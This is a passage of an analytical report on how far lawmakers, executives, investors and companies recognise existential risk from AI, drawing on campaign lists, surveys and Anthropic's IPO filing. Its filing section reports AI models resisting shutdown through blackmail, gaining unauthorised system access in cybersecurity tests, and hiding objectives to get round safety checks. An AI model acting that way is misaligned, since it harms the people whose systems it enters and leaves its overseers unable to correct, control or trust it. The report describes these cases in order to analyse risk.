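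The coalition is cross-party, as ControlAI says, but some parties are much better represented than others. The MPs on its published list include all four Greens and all four Plaid Cymru members elected in 2024. Only three are Conservatives, though the party won 121 seats, and none belong to Reform UK. Conservatives are better represented among the peers, who include Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI. Small parties have less to lose by warning about AI than parties that might govern, which would have to regulate it and might want to attract investment in it.

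ControlAI was recruiting parliamentarians twice as fast as Zero Hour, a campaign for a climate and nature bill, and on a much less familiar subject. Zero Hour took about five and a half years to recruit 246, or 45 a year. lgonza, who made the comparison, also included Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, a climate campaign that got 412 MPs to sign a parliamentary motion and ended in the Climate Change Act of 2008. ControlAI had about 46 MPs. Eleven MPs put their names to an amendment on emergency shutdown powers in March 2026, which is a better guide to how many would spend effort on the issue.

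Baroness Berger, who leads the campaign in Parliament, told Ahmed that companies were racing towards superintelligence despite acknowledging that it could threaten humanity's existence. When asked what success would look like, she named recognition of the threat and guardrails, but also "serious and significant investment in U.K. sovereign AI capabilities". Investing in AI and guarding against the threat are compatible if Britain builds only safe and fairly modest systems, but she did not say which should take priority if they conflicted.

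### Counting the US Congress

Nobody has collected signatures in Congress on the same scale, so people have searched for members' public statements instead. The most systematic attempt is *What Washington Says About AGI*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. The project, which cost a few hundred dollars, used one language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to search the web for every member's statements on AI. It then used another, GPT-4o, to score how seriously each member took AGI, how much they worried about existential risk and how preoccupied they were with China.

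The post found that roughly 20 members of Congress took AGI seriously. It names 21: ten Republicans, ten Democrats and Bernie Sanders, an independent. It describes 14 of them, including only four Republicans, as at least somewhat concerned about safety. Those 14 make up 2.6 per cent of Congress.

The quotations that put members on the list vary widely. Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, is a clear case of step 2. He said he could not ignore scientists who worried about the end of humanity, even if the chance was one in a thousand, because "one in a 1000 happens". Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, talked about "bad guys" using AI to create pandemics, which is a catastrophic risk but involves no loss of control. Representative Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, called AI one of the century's most consequential technologies, a view almost any technology investor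 would share. Only about half a dozen of the 21 are quoted on humanity's survival or on humans losing control of machines, and all of those are Democrats or Sanders.

Several of the Republicans accept that AI will be extremely powerful and conclude that America should hurry. Representative Nancy Mace of South Carolina said that if the country fell behind China, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison". Bruce Westerman of Arkansas thought humankind might have been better off never discovering AI, but said "the cat's out of the bag" and the race was on. He may be more worried than some of ControlAI's signatories, but he would still be unlikely to vote to slow AI development.

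The author warns that the scores are noisy and found at least one minor mistake in the quotations. A bigger limitation is that the models found nothing substantial on AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress.

NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*, based on a similar database that a journalist built by hand, reported that views now largely follow party lines, with Democrats wanting more guardrails and Republicans mostly preferring to leave the industry alone. This is compatible with the earlier finding, despite the apparent difference, because it concerns what members want government to do about AI rather than how powerful they expect AI to become.

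Collections of quotations are less reliable than either database. *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat* (2025), a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everybody, reproduces fourteen statements as evidence that a growing number of officials do. The page has no rule for what qualifies and no record of officials who said the opposite. One statement is a refusal to vote for "the development of skynet", the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, but the speaker was mainly objecting to a plan to stop states from regulating AI. In another, Representative Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, calls artificial superintelligence one of the largest existential threats "that we face right now". Her full statement, as quoted in Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, began "Mr. Beall, your testimony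 makes clear that", so she was summarising a witness, though she seems to have agreed with him.

Counting words in official records would avoid some of this selectivity. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) counted mentions of artificial intelligence and machine learning, and found that they kept rising in 2020 in the US Congress and the British Parliament but fell in Canada's. These counts measure interest in AI rather than fear of it. Nobody appears to have published a comparable count for "superintelligence", "extinction" or "loss of control". Such a count would need careful reading, because legislators also discuss the extinction of species and the loss of control of borders, and Trump's loose use of "super intelligence" has made that a poor search term too.

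### Hearings before September 2026

On 25 June 2025 Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who now works for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, testified to a House committee on competition with China. He said America was in two races, according to the transcript of the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). One was the familiar contest with China for commercial and military advantage. The other was the race towards superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time" because people might lose control of such systems whoever built them. He asked Congress to set up a classified programme to measure that risk, and to consider narrow talks with Beijing if uncontrollable systems seemed close.

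The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, opened the hearing with a speech about a new Cold War and did not mention losing control of AI. The senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, showed a clip from *The Matrix* in which the last humans fight an army of machines. He said that AI, whether American or Chinese, "should not be released until we know it is safe".

Some Republicans were shaken too. Dusty Johnson of South Dakota said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of many of these committee members", according to Transformer. Nathaniel Moran of Texas asked about AI systems that automate AI research. Another witness, the defence analyst Thomas Mahnken, took the opposing view that America could lose if fear slowed it down and China overtook it. Transformer wrote that the lawmakers' grasp of the subject would have been unthinkable a few months earlier,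 but also that Congress seemed ready to stop states from regulating AI for ten years.

The Canadian Parliament held a series of hearings on AI risk and superintelligence, for which ControlAI claims credit. One of its staff had met about 100 Canadian lawmakers in nine months. Nearly all the witnesses ControlAI names were already campaigning on the danger, including its own chief executive, Andrea Miotti, and Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. The hearings show that Canadian lawmakers were willing to hear the warning at length, but not how many believed it.

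A House subcommittee held a round table on AI on 16 April 2026, after Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos because of its hacking abilities. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked the panel whether "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction", according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article on the website of Rep. Dave Min, who took part. Robert Atkinson, who founded the think tank where Omaar worked, responded to the lawmakers' worries by saying "I don't think it's going to kill us", though he wanted the government to fund safety research seriously.

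Of the eight members in the article, only Crane raised the possibility directly. Min, a California Democrat, feared a revolution if Congress did not deal with AI's effects on his constituents. Others asked about fake pornography, energy use and chatbots handling government data. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, had a specific fear about losing control, that an AI system might refuse on moral grounds to let American forces kill somebody. Burlison compared one company's automated factories to *Star Trek* and asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms.

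Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, was vaguer when Raw Story asked him about AI that spring for *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*. He spoke of "enormous productivity gains but also very real downside risks". Those risks could include anything from a hacked bank to extinction, so a careful count would have to exclude him.

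### Lawmakers who say nothing

Most legislators appear in none of these counts, probably because they have not thought about the question. García Martínez estimated that 80 to 85 per cent of the parliamentarians she met in her first months were only somewhat familiar with AI. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" An MP typically has only three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems.

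Some lawmakers have thought about the risk and are unconvinced. One told ControlAI that if a company were building something unacceptably dangerous, its board would step in, because "That is what boards are for!" Others doubted that governments could manage so powerful a technology when they had failed to get videos of suicides off the internet. These lawmakers might accept the whole argument for the risk and still decline to sign because they see no use in signing.

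People also missed lawmakers who had been worried for years. Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, gave a speech in 2007 about the dangers of superintelligence, long before anyone kept lists of concerned lawmakers. He now says that humanity may meet a more intelligent species within our lifetimes, and that the last such meeting "did not work out so well for the Neanderthals".

Ministers are the most important people missing from the British list. By convention they defend government policy in public, so they can't easily sign a campaign statement that demands a different policy. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference in February 2025 that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs". He is not among the signatories of ControlAI's statement, although his words were stronger than anything in it.

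## What surveys of officials, executives and fund managers find

Anonymous surveys can capture the views of ministers and fund managers who would never sign a campaign statement, but pollsters have rarely asked people in power directly whether AI might end humanity. The best-known exception is a June 2023 poll in which 42 per cent of 119 chief executives said that AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years. Most other surveys of officials and investors have covered AI's harms in general, regulation or risks to financial markets. Some of these groups have become more worried about AI, but their answers reveal little about whether they fear extinction.

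### The Yale poll of chief executives

Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, a Yale professor, runs an invitation-only summit for chief executives. His institute polled participants at an online meeting in June 2023, about two weeks after the Center for AI Safety released its extinction statement. According to Fortune (2023), 34 per cent said AI could destroy humanity within ten years, and another 8 per cent said it could do so within five. The respondents included the heads of Walmart and Coca-Cola. Sonnenfeld called the findings "pretty dark and alarming", though CNN's *42% of CEOs say AI could destroy humanity* reported little agreement among the executives about AI's risks and opportunities.

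Suppose for a moment that the 119 were a random sample of chief executives. The usual formula for the margin of error, at 95 per cent confidence, is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share who gave an answer and n is the number of respondents. For this poll:

1.96 × √(0.42 × 0.58 / 119) ≈ 0.089

The margin of error is about 9 percentage points either way, so the true share among all chief executives would probably be between 33 and 51 per cent.

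But the sample was not random, because Sonnenfeld chose whom to invite and the executives chose whether to attend. According to the blog post *Yale CEO Summit June 2023* (2023), the theme of the meeting was AI, which may have attracted people who were worried about the technology or keen to sell it. The true share would be about 27 per cent if worried executives were twice as likely to take part as the others, and about 59 per cent if they were half as likely. Both figures are outside the margin of error, which accounts only for chance.

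The question's wording would have limited the result even with a perfect sample. An executive could agree that AI "has the potential" to destroy humanity whether they put the chance of disaster at one in ten thousand or one in two. The answers therefore show that 42 per cent of the executives had reached step 2 on the scale, accepting the risk as possible, but not how many had reached step 3 by judging it likely.

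Some press reports overstated the result. Gizmodo's *42% of CEOs Think AI Will Destroy Humanity* turned a possibility into a prediction, and The Express Tribune's *42 CEOs think AI might destroy humanity this decade* (2023) described 42 per cent as a "vast majority". The Express Tribune also reported that the other 58 per cent thought it would not happen at all, while other outlets reported that they were not worried. Executives could consider the risk possible without worrying about it, so it isn't clear how many rejected it. Sonnenfeld does not seem to have published a repeat of the question.

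### How wording changes the answer

The results of public polls depend heavily on the question. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, asked people to name three possible causes of human extinction by 2100 without giving them a list. About 7 per cent of American respondents and 11 per cent of Dutch ones mentioned AI, according to Rethink Priorities, a research organisation. But when the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules on AI, asked American voters whether AI could eventually threaten human existence, 76 per cent said yes.

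The two polls had different samples, so wording may not explain the whole 69-point gap. Still, the gap is nearly eight times the Yale poll's margin of error. The likeliest explanation is that few people think of AI when they think about extinction, but most will accept the idea once a pollster suggests it. Rethink Priorities pointed out that an open question stops people from choosing a danger they had never considered. But someone who names AI as a possible cause of extinction in answer to an open question may still think extinction very unlikely.

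Questions about policy are an even less direct measure of belief. *Brits Want to Ban ‘Smarter Than Human’ AI* (Perrigo, 2025) reported on a poll in which the British public favoured much stricter rules than its government did. Someone could support a ban on smarter-than-human AI because they expect AI to take their job.

Asking for a probability would be more informative, and AI researchers have answered such a question. In 2023 AI Impacts, a research project, asked people who had published at six leading AI conferences how likely it was that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, which is close to this report's definition of existential catastrophe. About 2,700 researchers took part, and half of the respondents gave a probability of 5 per cent or more, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

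The two surveys asked different questions, so their similar results do not show that researchers and chief executives were about equally worried. A researcher had to give at least 5 per cent to be counted in that half, whereas an executive could agree with the Yale statement at any probability above zero. If AI Impacts had used Yale's wording, many of the researchers who gave 1 or 2 per cent could have said yes. But Yale's ten-year deadline would have excluded researchers who expected the danger to come later.

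The expert survey has problems too. Only about 14 per cent of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited responded. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the questions because he thought many of them took the viewpoint of an "AI-doomer". If other sceptics declined for the same reason, the survey overstates how worried the field was.

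The Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024) also changed the meaning of the result. It presented 5 per cent as the risk if AI became smarter than humans, but as Scientific American describes the question, the researchers did not have to assume that this would happen. A researcher who puts the overall risk of extinction at 5 per cent and the chance of superintelligence at 50 per cent, and who thinks only superintelligence could cause extinction, must put the risk at 10 per cent if superintelligence arrives.

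### Legislators, aides and security officials

YouGov surveyed 108 British MPs between 3 and 31 May 2023, almost entirely before the extinction statement came out on 30 May. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) reports that 44 per cent felt optimistic about AI and only 23 per cent felt they understood what it meant for citizens and society. The survey topics Appraise listed included jobs, fairness, disinformation and the speed of developments, but not extinction.

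MPs answered a somewhat more relevant question in early 2026. Teneo, a consultancy that advises companies on communication, commissioned surveys of 102 MPs and 2,004 adults to find out which arguments about AI were most persuasive, and published the results in *Persuasion with Precision* (2026). Both groups chose from the same six arguments against AI. One was that AI is developing faster than the rules meant to control it, and that "it may do large-scale or irreversible harm in ways we cannot predict".

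| Argument against AI | MPs | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and abuse | 31% | 22% |
| Unpredictable harm | 29% | 24% |
| Loss of middle-income jobs | 17% | 15% |
| Damage to creative industries | 10% | 13% |
| Use of electricity and other resources | 8% | 6% |
| Surveillance and bias | 5% | 11% |

MPs from the two largest parties chose unpredictable harm at similar rates, 33 per cent for Labour and 35 per cent for the Conservatives, though only 21 Conservatives took part. The overall 5-point gap between MPs and the public is within the margin of error, which is about 8 or 9 points for 102 MPs. Teneo also asked 502 technology professionals which argument would most persuade the public to oppose a bigger role for AI. Only about one in six chose unpredictable harm, and more chose jobs.

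The two groups answered different questions, however. Members of the public chose what they considered the most important drawback of AI, while MPs chose the argument they thought would be most persuasive "to MPs", so they were describing their colleagues as well as themselves. Asking MPs this way is a reasonable method of learning about opinions they might be embarrassed to admit, but it also means an MP may report a fear she does not share.

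"Irreversible harm" could mean extinction, but it could also mean a ruined banking system. An MP who was annoyed at the slow pace of regulation might have chosen the argument for its first half alone. The 29 per cent is about four times the share of British legislators who had signed ControlAI's statement, but the surveyed MPs did not have to put their names to anything, and the wording they were shown did not mention extinction.

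Surveys of congressional staff are less directly relevant. In early 2026, 57 per cent of aides in a CNCT Capitol Pulse survey wanted a mix of federal and state rules on AI, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *New Survey Reveals Majority of Congressional Aides Favor Federal-State Hybrid* (2026). HillFaith's *HILL STAFF VIEWS* reported almost identical support from Republican and Democratic aides. In April, only 11 per cent of respondents to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) thought Congress was likely to pass a federal AI framework before the next Congress began.

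The most relevant survey of policymakers is *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. The institute questioned 111 national security professionals, including former under secretaries and retired generals and admirals. A majority put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate to keep pursuing global AI leadership. The institute released the survey on 2 September, before most of that month's public warnings.

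This result comes close to step 4 on the scale, because the respondents had to weigh the risk against a competing aim. But "at or above" combines people who put the risk exactly at their limit, and can still support the pursuit of leadership, with people who put it above their limit and should want to slow down or change course. The headline result does not show how large the second group was. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) explains that the survey covered the danger of losing control of advanced AI. It also covered weapons, cybersecurity and intelligence, so many respondents may have imagined a catastrophe that humanity would survive. The Future of Life Institute supported the project, which is a reason to look carefully at the wording but not to dismiss the answers.

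### Whose worry has grown

The Yale and national security polls each took place only once, and the two surveys of MPs used different questions, so they cannot show whether opinion is changing. Local officials in the United States are one of the few groups of policymakers to have answered the same question twice.

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. The share who took a negative view of AI's impact up to 2100 rose from 35 to 55 per cent. With samples of this size, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 6 points, so the change was almost certainly real. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys and is an obvious possible cause. Hatz and colleagues did not ask about extinction separately, and they ran the second survey three years before the events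 of 2026.

The World Economic Forum surveys business leaders, officials and academics every year. In the latest survey, published in its *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), more than 1,300 people rated the severity of 33 risks. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th over the next two years and 5th over the next ten. Its ten-year rank was 6th in both 2024 and 2025.

The same edition of the survey ranked the risk from AI 30th over the shorter period and 5th over the longer one, which shows that respondents expected AI to do more damage later. The Nightly's *Tariffs and AI’s downside pose top global risks for business* wrongly reported this as a rise from 30th the previous year to 5th. AI did enter the top ten risks for the current year for the first time, at 8th, which was a small sign of growing concern about the near future, though only 4 per cent of respondents chose it.

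Ranks are an awkward measure of fear because a risk can move up when people worry less about the others. The category is also very broad, and the forum's discussion of it covers labour markets, society and global security. The forum published the report in January 2026, so the ranks don't measure the effect of that year's incidents.

In an earlier edition of the Punchbowl News survey of congressional staff, 13 per cent expected Congress to pass AI regulation that year, about the same as the 11 per cent in 2026. The wording changed between the two editions, and both results measure whether staff expect Congress to act more than how concerned they are about AI.

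AI researchers are the group surveyed most regularly about existential risk, with three AI Impacts surveys between 2016 and 2023. No comparable series exists for legislators or investors.

### What fund managers fear

Bank of America asks fund managers every month to name the biggest "tail risk", an unlikely event that would badly damage markets. In January 2026 they ranked geopolitical conflict first and an AI bubble second, according to Euro2day's *BofA*. The German article *Bank of America* (2026) reported that geopolitics led again in April, with 44 per cent of managers choosing it. In September and October the top answer was a disorderly rise in bond yields, at 31 to 33 per cent.

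AI then became the main worry. The November survey ran from the 6th to the 12th, shortly after the midterm elections and about two months after AI insiders' warnings of extinction made headlines. Of its 193 participants, 169 answered the global questions, according to Globes' *לראשונה זה 20 שנה*. An AI bubble was the biggest tail risk for 34 per cent of them, up from 23 per cent in October, Kommersant's *Bank of America* reported. Another 31 per cent chose a credit event, such as a default, at one of the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres.

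Almost two-thirds of the managers named a danger connected with AI, but both dangers were financial. Another 13 per cent still chose bond yields, which left only 22 per cent for all other answers. None of these accounts lists extinction or loss of control among the answers, and the bank probably did not offer them.

The result is not evidence that fund managers reject existential risk. A manager who feared extinction might still have chosen the bubble, because the survey is about markets, each manager can pick only one risk, and a client can at least do something about a fall in share prices.

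Fund managers' fear of an AI bubble suggests that few of them expected AI to become overwhelmingly powerful in the near future. People who fear a bubble think that the technology will earn too little to justify the cost of the data centres, whereas people who fear superintelligence think that it will be able to do almost anything. The two fears are compatible, since a company could go bankrupt shortly before a rival succeeded, but a person who holds one has less reason to hold the other. According to Teleborsa's *BofA, gestori hanno ridotto l'esposizione al settore tech* (2026), 52 per cent of managers expected a hyperscaler to announce a cut in investment within six months, up from 30 per cent a month earlier. The share who thought that companies were investing too much exceeded the share who thought they were investing too little by a record 38 points.

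The managers were otherwise optimistic. Only 3 per cent expected a severe economic downturn in the next year, and most thought shares would do better than other assets in 2027. They held just 3.6 per cent of their portfolios in cash, and would probably have held more if they had expected a disaster of any kind within the year.

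## What companies tell investors in securities filings

In October 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that advanced AI might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, called it the first company in modern history to go to "such existential extremes" in an offering document. But companies have good reasons under American law to include such a warning even if their managers think the danger is remote.

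### What the law requires

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public first files a registration document, usually Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator. The document has to describe the company's risk factors, which are the material factors that make the investment speculative or risky.

The Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that a fact is legally "material" if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. This test is harder to apply to an event that may never happen than to last year's revenue, and the Court addressed such events in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). Basic, an industrial company, had falsely denied three times that it was discussing a merger. Shareholders who had sold their stock before the merger then sued. The Court held that the importance of an uncertain event depends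 on both its probability and its magnitude, so an unlikely event can be material if it would do enough damage.

The Court did not prescribe a formula, but multiplying the two gives a rough idea:

expected loss = probability × size of the loss

Anthropic (2026) sold its shares at $83. A 1 per cent chance of a disaster that made them worthless would mean an expected loss of 83 cents a share. According to The State of AI, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the decade at more than 10 per cent. At 10 per cent, the expected loss would be $8.30 a share, which a reasonable investor would want to know about.

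Under this measure of harm, extinction counts for no more than bankruptcy, because an investor can't lose more than the whole investment. Extinction would also kill people who had never bought the shares, so the risk of it gives an investor little reason to choose a different company. A smaller disaster could matter more to that choice. If an Anthropic model helped to kill a thousand people, lawsuits and new regulation might make Anthropic's shares worthless without harming the owners of a supermarket chain.

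The pressure to disclose comes mainly from section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. It lets buyers sue if a registration document contains a false statement about something material, or omits a material fact that the company had to include. They do not need to show that anyone meant to deceive them. The company has very few defences, though its directors and the banks selling the shares can escape liability by proving that they investigated carefully. Damages cannot exceed the offering price, so the theoretical maximum for the 1.127 billion shares in Anthropic's offering is about $94 billion. An extra sentence is a tiny burden compared with that liability, so lawyers tend to include it.

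Courts have also allowed lawsuits over warnings that describe a danger as hypothetical after it has happened. Facebook told investors that misuse of its users' data could harm the business when the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already misused that data. A federal appeals court let shareholders sue over this in 2023, and the Supreme Court left the ruling in place the following year. If a problem has already occurred, a careful lawyer will now disclose that as well as warn that it may happen again.

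### Anthropic's warnings

Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*, published on 10 September 2026, listed some joke risk factors, beginning with "no guarantee" that the company's products would not "precipitate the collapse of civilization". Anthropic made its real S-1 public on 26 October, and parts of it were similar.

In the passage of its IPO filing that made headlines, Anthropic warned that advanced AI systems without enough safeguards and oversight could pose existential risks, particularly if they were "misused, replicated, weaponized" or allowed to operate with a high degree of autonomy, according to Mint. Anthropic added that such concerns had been raised "both within our organization and by other researchers, regulators, policymakers, and industry participants", according to International Business Times UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*.

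The company is therefore reporting a concern that some of its staff and many outsiders hold, without stating that it shares the concern. The passage also gives no probability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that existential risk appears only briefly and "in the passive voice", and that the company plays down the danger to sound normal. Amodei, the chief executive, has been much blunter elsewhere. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that Amodei puts the chance of doom at between 10 and 25 per cent. On the scale of recognition, the passage is at step 2, accepting the risk as possible, while Amodei has been at step 3 for years.

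Anthropic wrote in more detail about loss of control. It warned that models might "resist shutdown" and use "blackmail" to keep running, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Press accounts differ on whether this has already happened. International Business Times UK reported that the warning was about future systems and that Anthropic did not claim Claude behaves this way today. Mills reported that the company's models had already behaved in ways resembling blackmail. Mills is probably right, because in 2025 Anthropic published tests in which a Claude model threatened to reveal a fictional engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. Protos' *Anthropic goes public in one of the largest IPOs ever* also reproduces a heading from the filing that begins "Our models have in the past behaved, and may in the future behave", which is how a lawyer would word the risk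 after the Facebook case.

Anthropic also reported that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One found a password, used it to gain administrator control and read someone's personal information. The company said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight.

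A less sensational passage is closer to the argument for existential risk. Anthropic told investors that its models "write a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly carry out its research, including its safety research. A model with the wrong aims could therefore undermine the research meant to detect it, or plant weaknesses in the training of later models. Anthropic also said that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they were aligned "may decline as a result", as Nolan reported. The company could therefore become less able to check its models while relying on them to do more of the checking.

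Recursive self-improvement would make this worse. One generation of models could pass on flaws that are "difficult to detect or remediate" to the next, and new models could arrive faster than Anthropic can test and safeguard them. Yet as Mowshowitz reads the filing, Anthropic makes recursive self-improvement the core of its business plan and warns that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. Investors have to worry both that the company will automate its research too slowly to compete and that it will do so too fast to stay in control. A company determined to avoid losing control would have to tell investors that it might fall behind its rivals as a result.

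Anthropic also doubted that it could buy enough insurance. It said a catastrophic incident might cause more damage than any single insurer, or potentially "the insurance industry in the aggregate", had the capacity to cover. This is a catastrophic risk rather than an existential one, since an insurance claim requires both the claimant and the insurer to survive. It could apply to a cyberattack that shut down several countries' power grids for a month.

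Almost every warning in Anthropic's filing ends with the harm to the company. Anthropic explained that even a disaster caused by a rival's model could hurt its own business through backlash and regulation. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the filing covers AI's risks to shareholders but omits the harm Anthropic's products could do to everyone else. He proposed a separate "Public Risk Statement". His complaint is a fair criticism of the law, but Anthropic's lawyers were disclosing what the law requires.

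### How much the length matters

According to most reports, the risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing, or 28 per cent. Mills counted 69,800 words, which would take more than four and a half hours to read at 250 words a minute. SEC rules require a short summary when a risk section exceeds 15 pages, and Anthropic's is six times that length.

The risk section is also about four and a half times as long as the 15,600-word one in the 2012 prospectus of Facebook, now Meta. But the risk section from Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, is 50,400 words long, and few people think quantum computers will cause human extinction. A long risk section is therefore poor evidence that a company's product is especially dangerous. Jay Ritter, a professor who studies share sales, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

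Many of the risks Anthropic lists are ordinary business risks. It depends on chips from Taiwan, and its five largest customers provide about a quarter of its revenue. It has committed to spend about $895 billion, substantially all of it on computing, whether or not demand keeps up. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, a guide for buyers, lists nine points, and the first four are the loss of Anthropic's technical lead, competition for computing power, Taiwan and the spending commitment. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* puts existential risk first, then covers much the same commercial risks.

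The lawyers also looked for unusual risks. They considered the possibility that Claude might be sentient, and warned that claims of "digital slavery" could lead to restrictions on the business. They set a low bar for including a risk, so listing extinction shows little about how likely the company thinks it is.

### What other companies disclose

SpaceX is a useful comparison because it owns the business behind the Grok chatbot, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, has warned for more than a decade that AI could destroy humanity. Risks took up 38 of the more than 250 pages in its prospectus, about 15 per cent, according to Mint. A commenter on the technology forum Hacker News posted a passage, apparently from that prospectus, about Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes. The dangers it lists are explicit or abusive content, misinformation, reputational damage and trouble with regulators. If risk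 factors mainly reflected a chief executive's beliefs, SpaceX's warnings would probably be at least as stark as Anthropic's, because Musk's fears for humanity are better known than Amodei's.

OpenAI would be a closer match to Anthropic, since it also develops frontier models as its main business and Altman signed the 2023 statement on extinction. According to Semafor, lawyers at Cooley and Wachtell were working on its listing by September 2026. Whatever they write about extinction will be partly a response to Anthropic's text. Lawyers borrow each other's risk factors because it is awkward to explain to a court why a client left out a danger that its closest competitor disclosed. If the warning spread through the industry for this reason, it would be weak evidence that more companies believed it.

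In their annual reports, the big listed technology companies have warned of AI harms that would not threaten the survival of the company or of humanity. Microsoft told shareholders in 2018 that its algorithms might be flawed and its data biased. Alphabet, which owns Google, warned in early 2019 that AI products could raise ethical, technological and legal problems that might hurt its brands. Meta's more recent reports have covered harmful content, bias, misinformation and intellectual property disputes, along with the chance that its spending on AI will not pay off. Nvidia has warned that it could suffer if customers' use of its technology has unintended consequences for society.

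The milder language does not show that people at these companies reject existential risk. Hassabis, who runs Alphabet's AI laboratory, signed the same extinction statement as Altman. The language has at least two other explanations. Most of Alphabet's money comes from advertising, so its lawyers have more immediate dangers to describe, such as an antitrust ruling. An annual report also carries less legal risk than an offering document. In 2024, in *Macquarie v. Moab*, the Supreme Court ruled that shareholders cannot use the main anti-fraud rule to sue a company for leaving something out, unless the omission makes its other statements misleading. Section 11 has no such limit, so leaving out existential risk would have been legally riskier for Anthropic than for Alphabet.

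### Counting the disclosures

Studies of large numbers of filings show that AI has quickly become a standard risk factor. The Conference Board, a business research group, found in *AI Risk Disclosures in the S&P 500* (2025) that 72 per cent of the largest American listed companies disclosed at least one material AI risk in 2025, up from 12 per cent in 2023. The most common risk was damage to reputation, which 38 per cent of companies disclosed, while 20 per cent disclosed cybersecurity risks.

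Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues (2025), in *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, examined more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 companies, including many small ones. The share that mentioned AI risk rose from 4 per cent in 2020 to 43 per cent in 2024. Legal and competitive risks were the most common. Attention to social harms such as fraud and cyberattacks also grew, though many disclosures were generic.

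Neither study's main findings include a figure for extinction or loss of control. The categories they report describe ordinary business harm, and a bank that warns about a biased lending algorithm counts toward the same total as a laboratory that warns about human extinction. The rise from 12 to 72 per cent is good evidence that companies now use AI and have noticed that it can go wrong, but it does not show a sixfold increase in concern about existential risk.

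Searching filings for "superintelligence" would work no better than searching the records of Congress, because company lawyers have also adopted Trump's use of the term. According to Protos, Anthropic's original S-1 did not use the term for any part of its business, but an amended version cites an executive order on the government's terminology and uses "super intelligence" and "artificial intelligence" interchangeably "to avoid confusion".

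### What a risk factor proves

A risk factor shows what a company's lawyers thought it prudent to disclose. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) lists lawyers from two outside firms, Wilson Sonsini and Freshfields, as well as Anthropic's own. The SEC may also have influenced the text. Anthropic submitted its first draft confidentially on 1 June and amended it five times before the public filing. SEC staff can ask for a fuller discussion of risks when they review a draft, as National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* explains, but companies also revise drafts for their own reasons.

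The lawyers were preparing for lawsuits over events smaller than extinction, such as a disaster or a new law that lowered the share price. Angry shareholders would then search for proof that the company had known about the danger, and they would find it easily. Hubinger had said in public that his colleagues "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. A prospectus that ignored the risk would have looked misleading beside those statements.

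The State of AI pointed out before the filing that existential risk had for five years been "an unusually cheap thing for Anthropic to discuss", and that the company would now have to set down its view of the risks in an SEC document. But candour also carries legal risk, and Anthropic told investors that its own public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". Reporting the concern without endorsing it is a sensible compromise between disclosing too little and giving litigants more to use. It also explains how journalists could call the document unusually candid while Mowshowitz thought it evasive, since any mention of human extinction is startling in an offering document, but the wording commits the company to very little.

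The September warnings probably made it harder to leave the subject out, but they may not be why the filing includes it. The first draft predates the warnings by more than three months. Comparing that draft's risk factors with those in the October version would help settle whether the warnings changed what Anthropic told investors.

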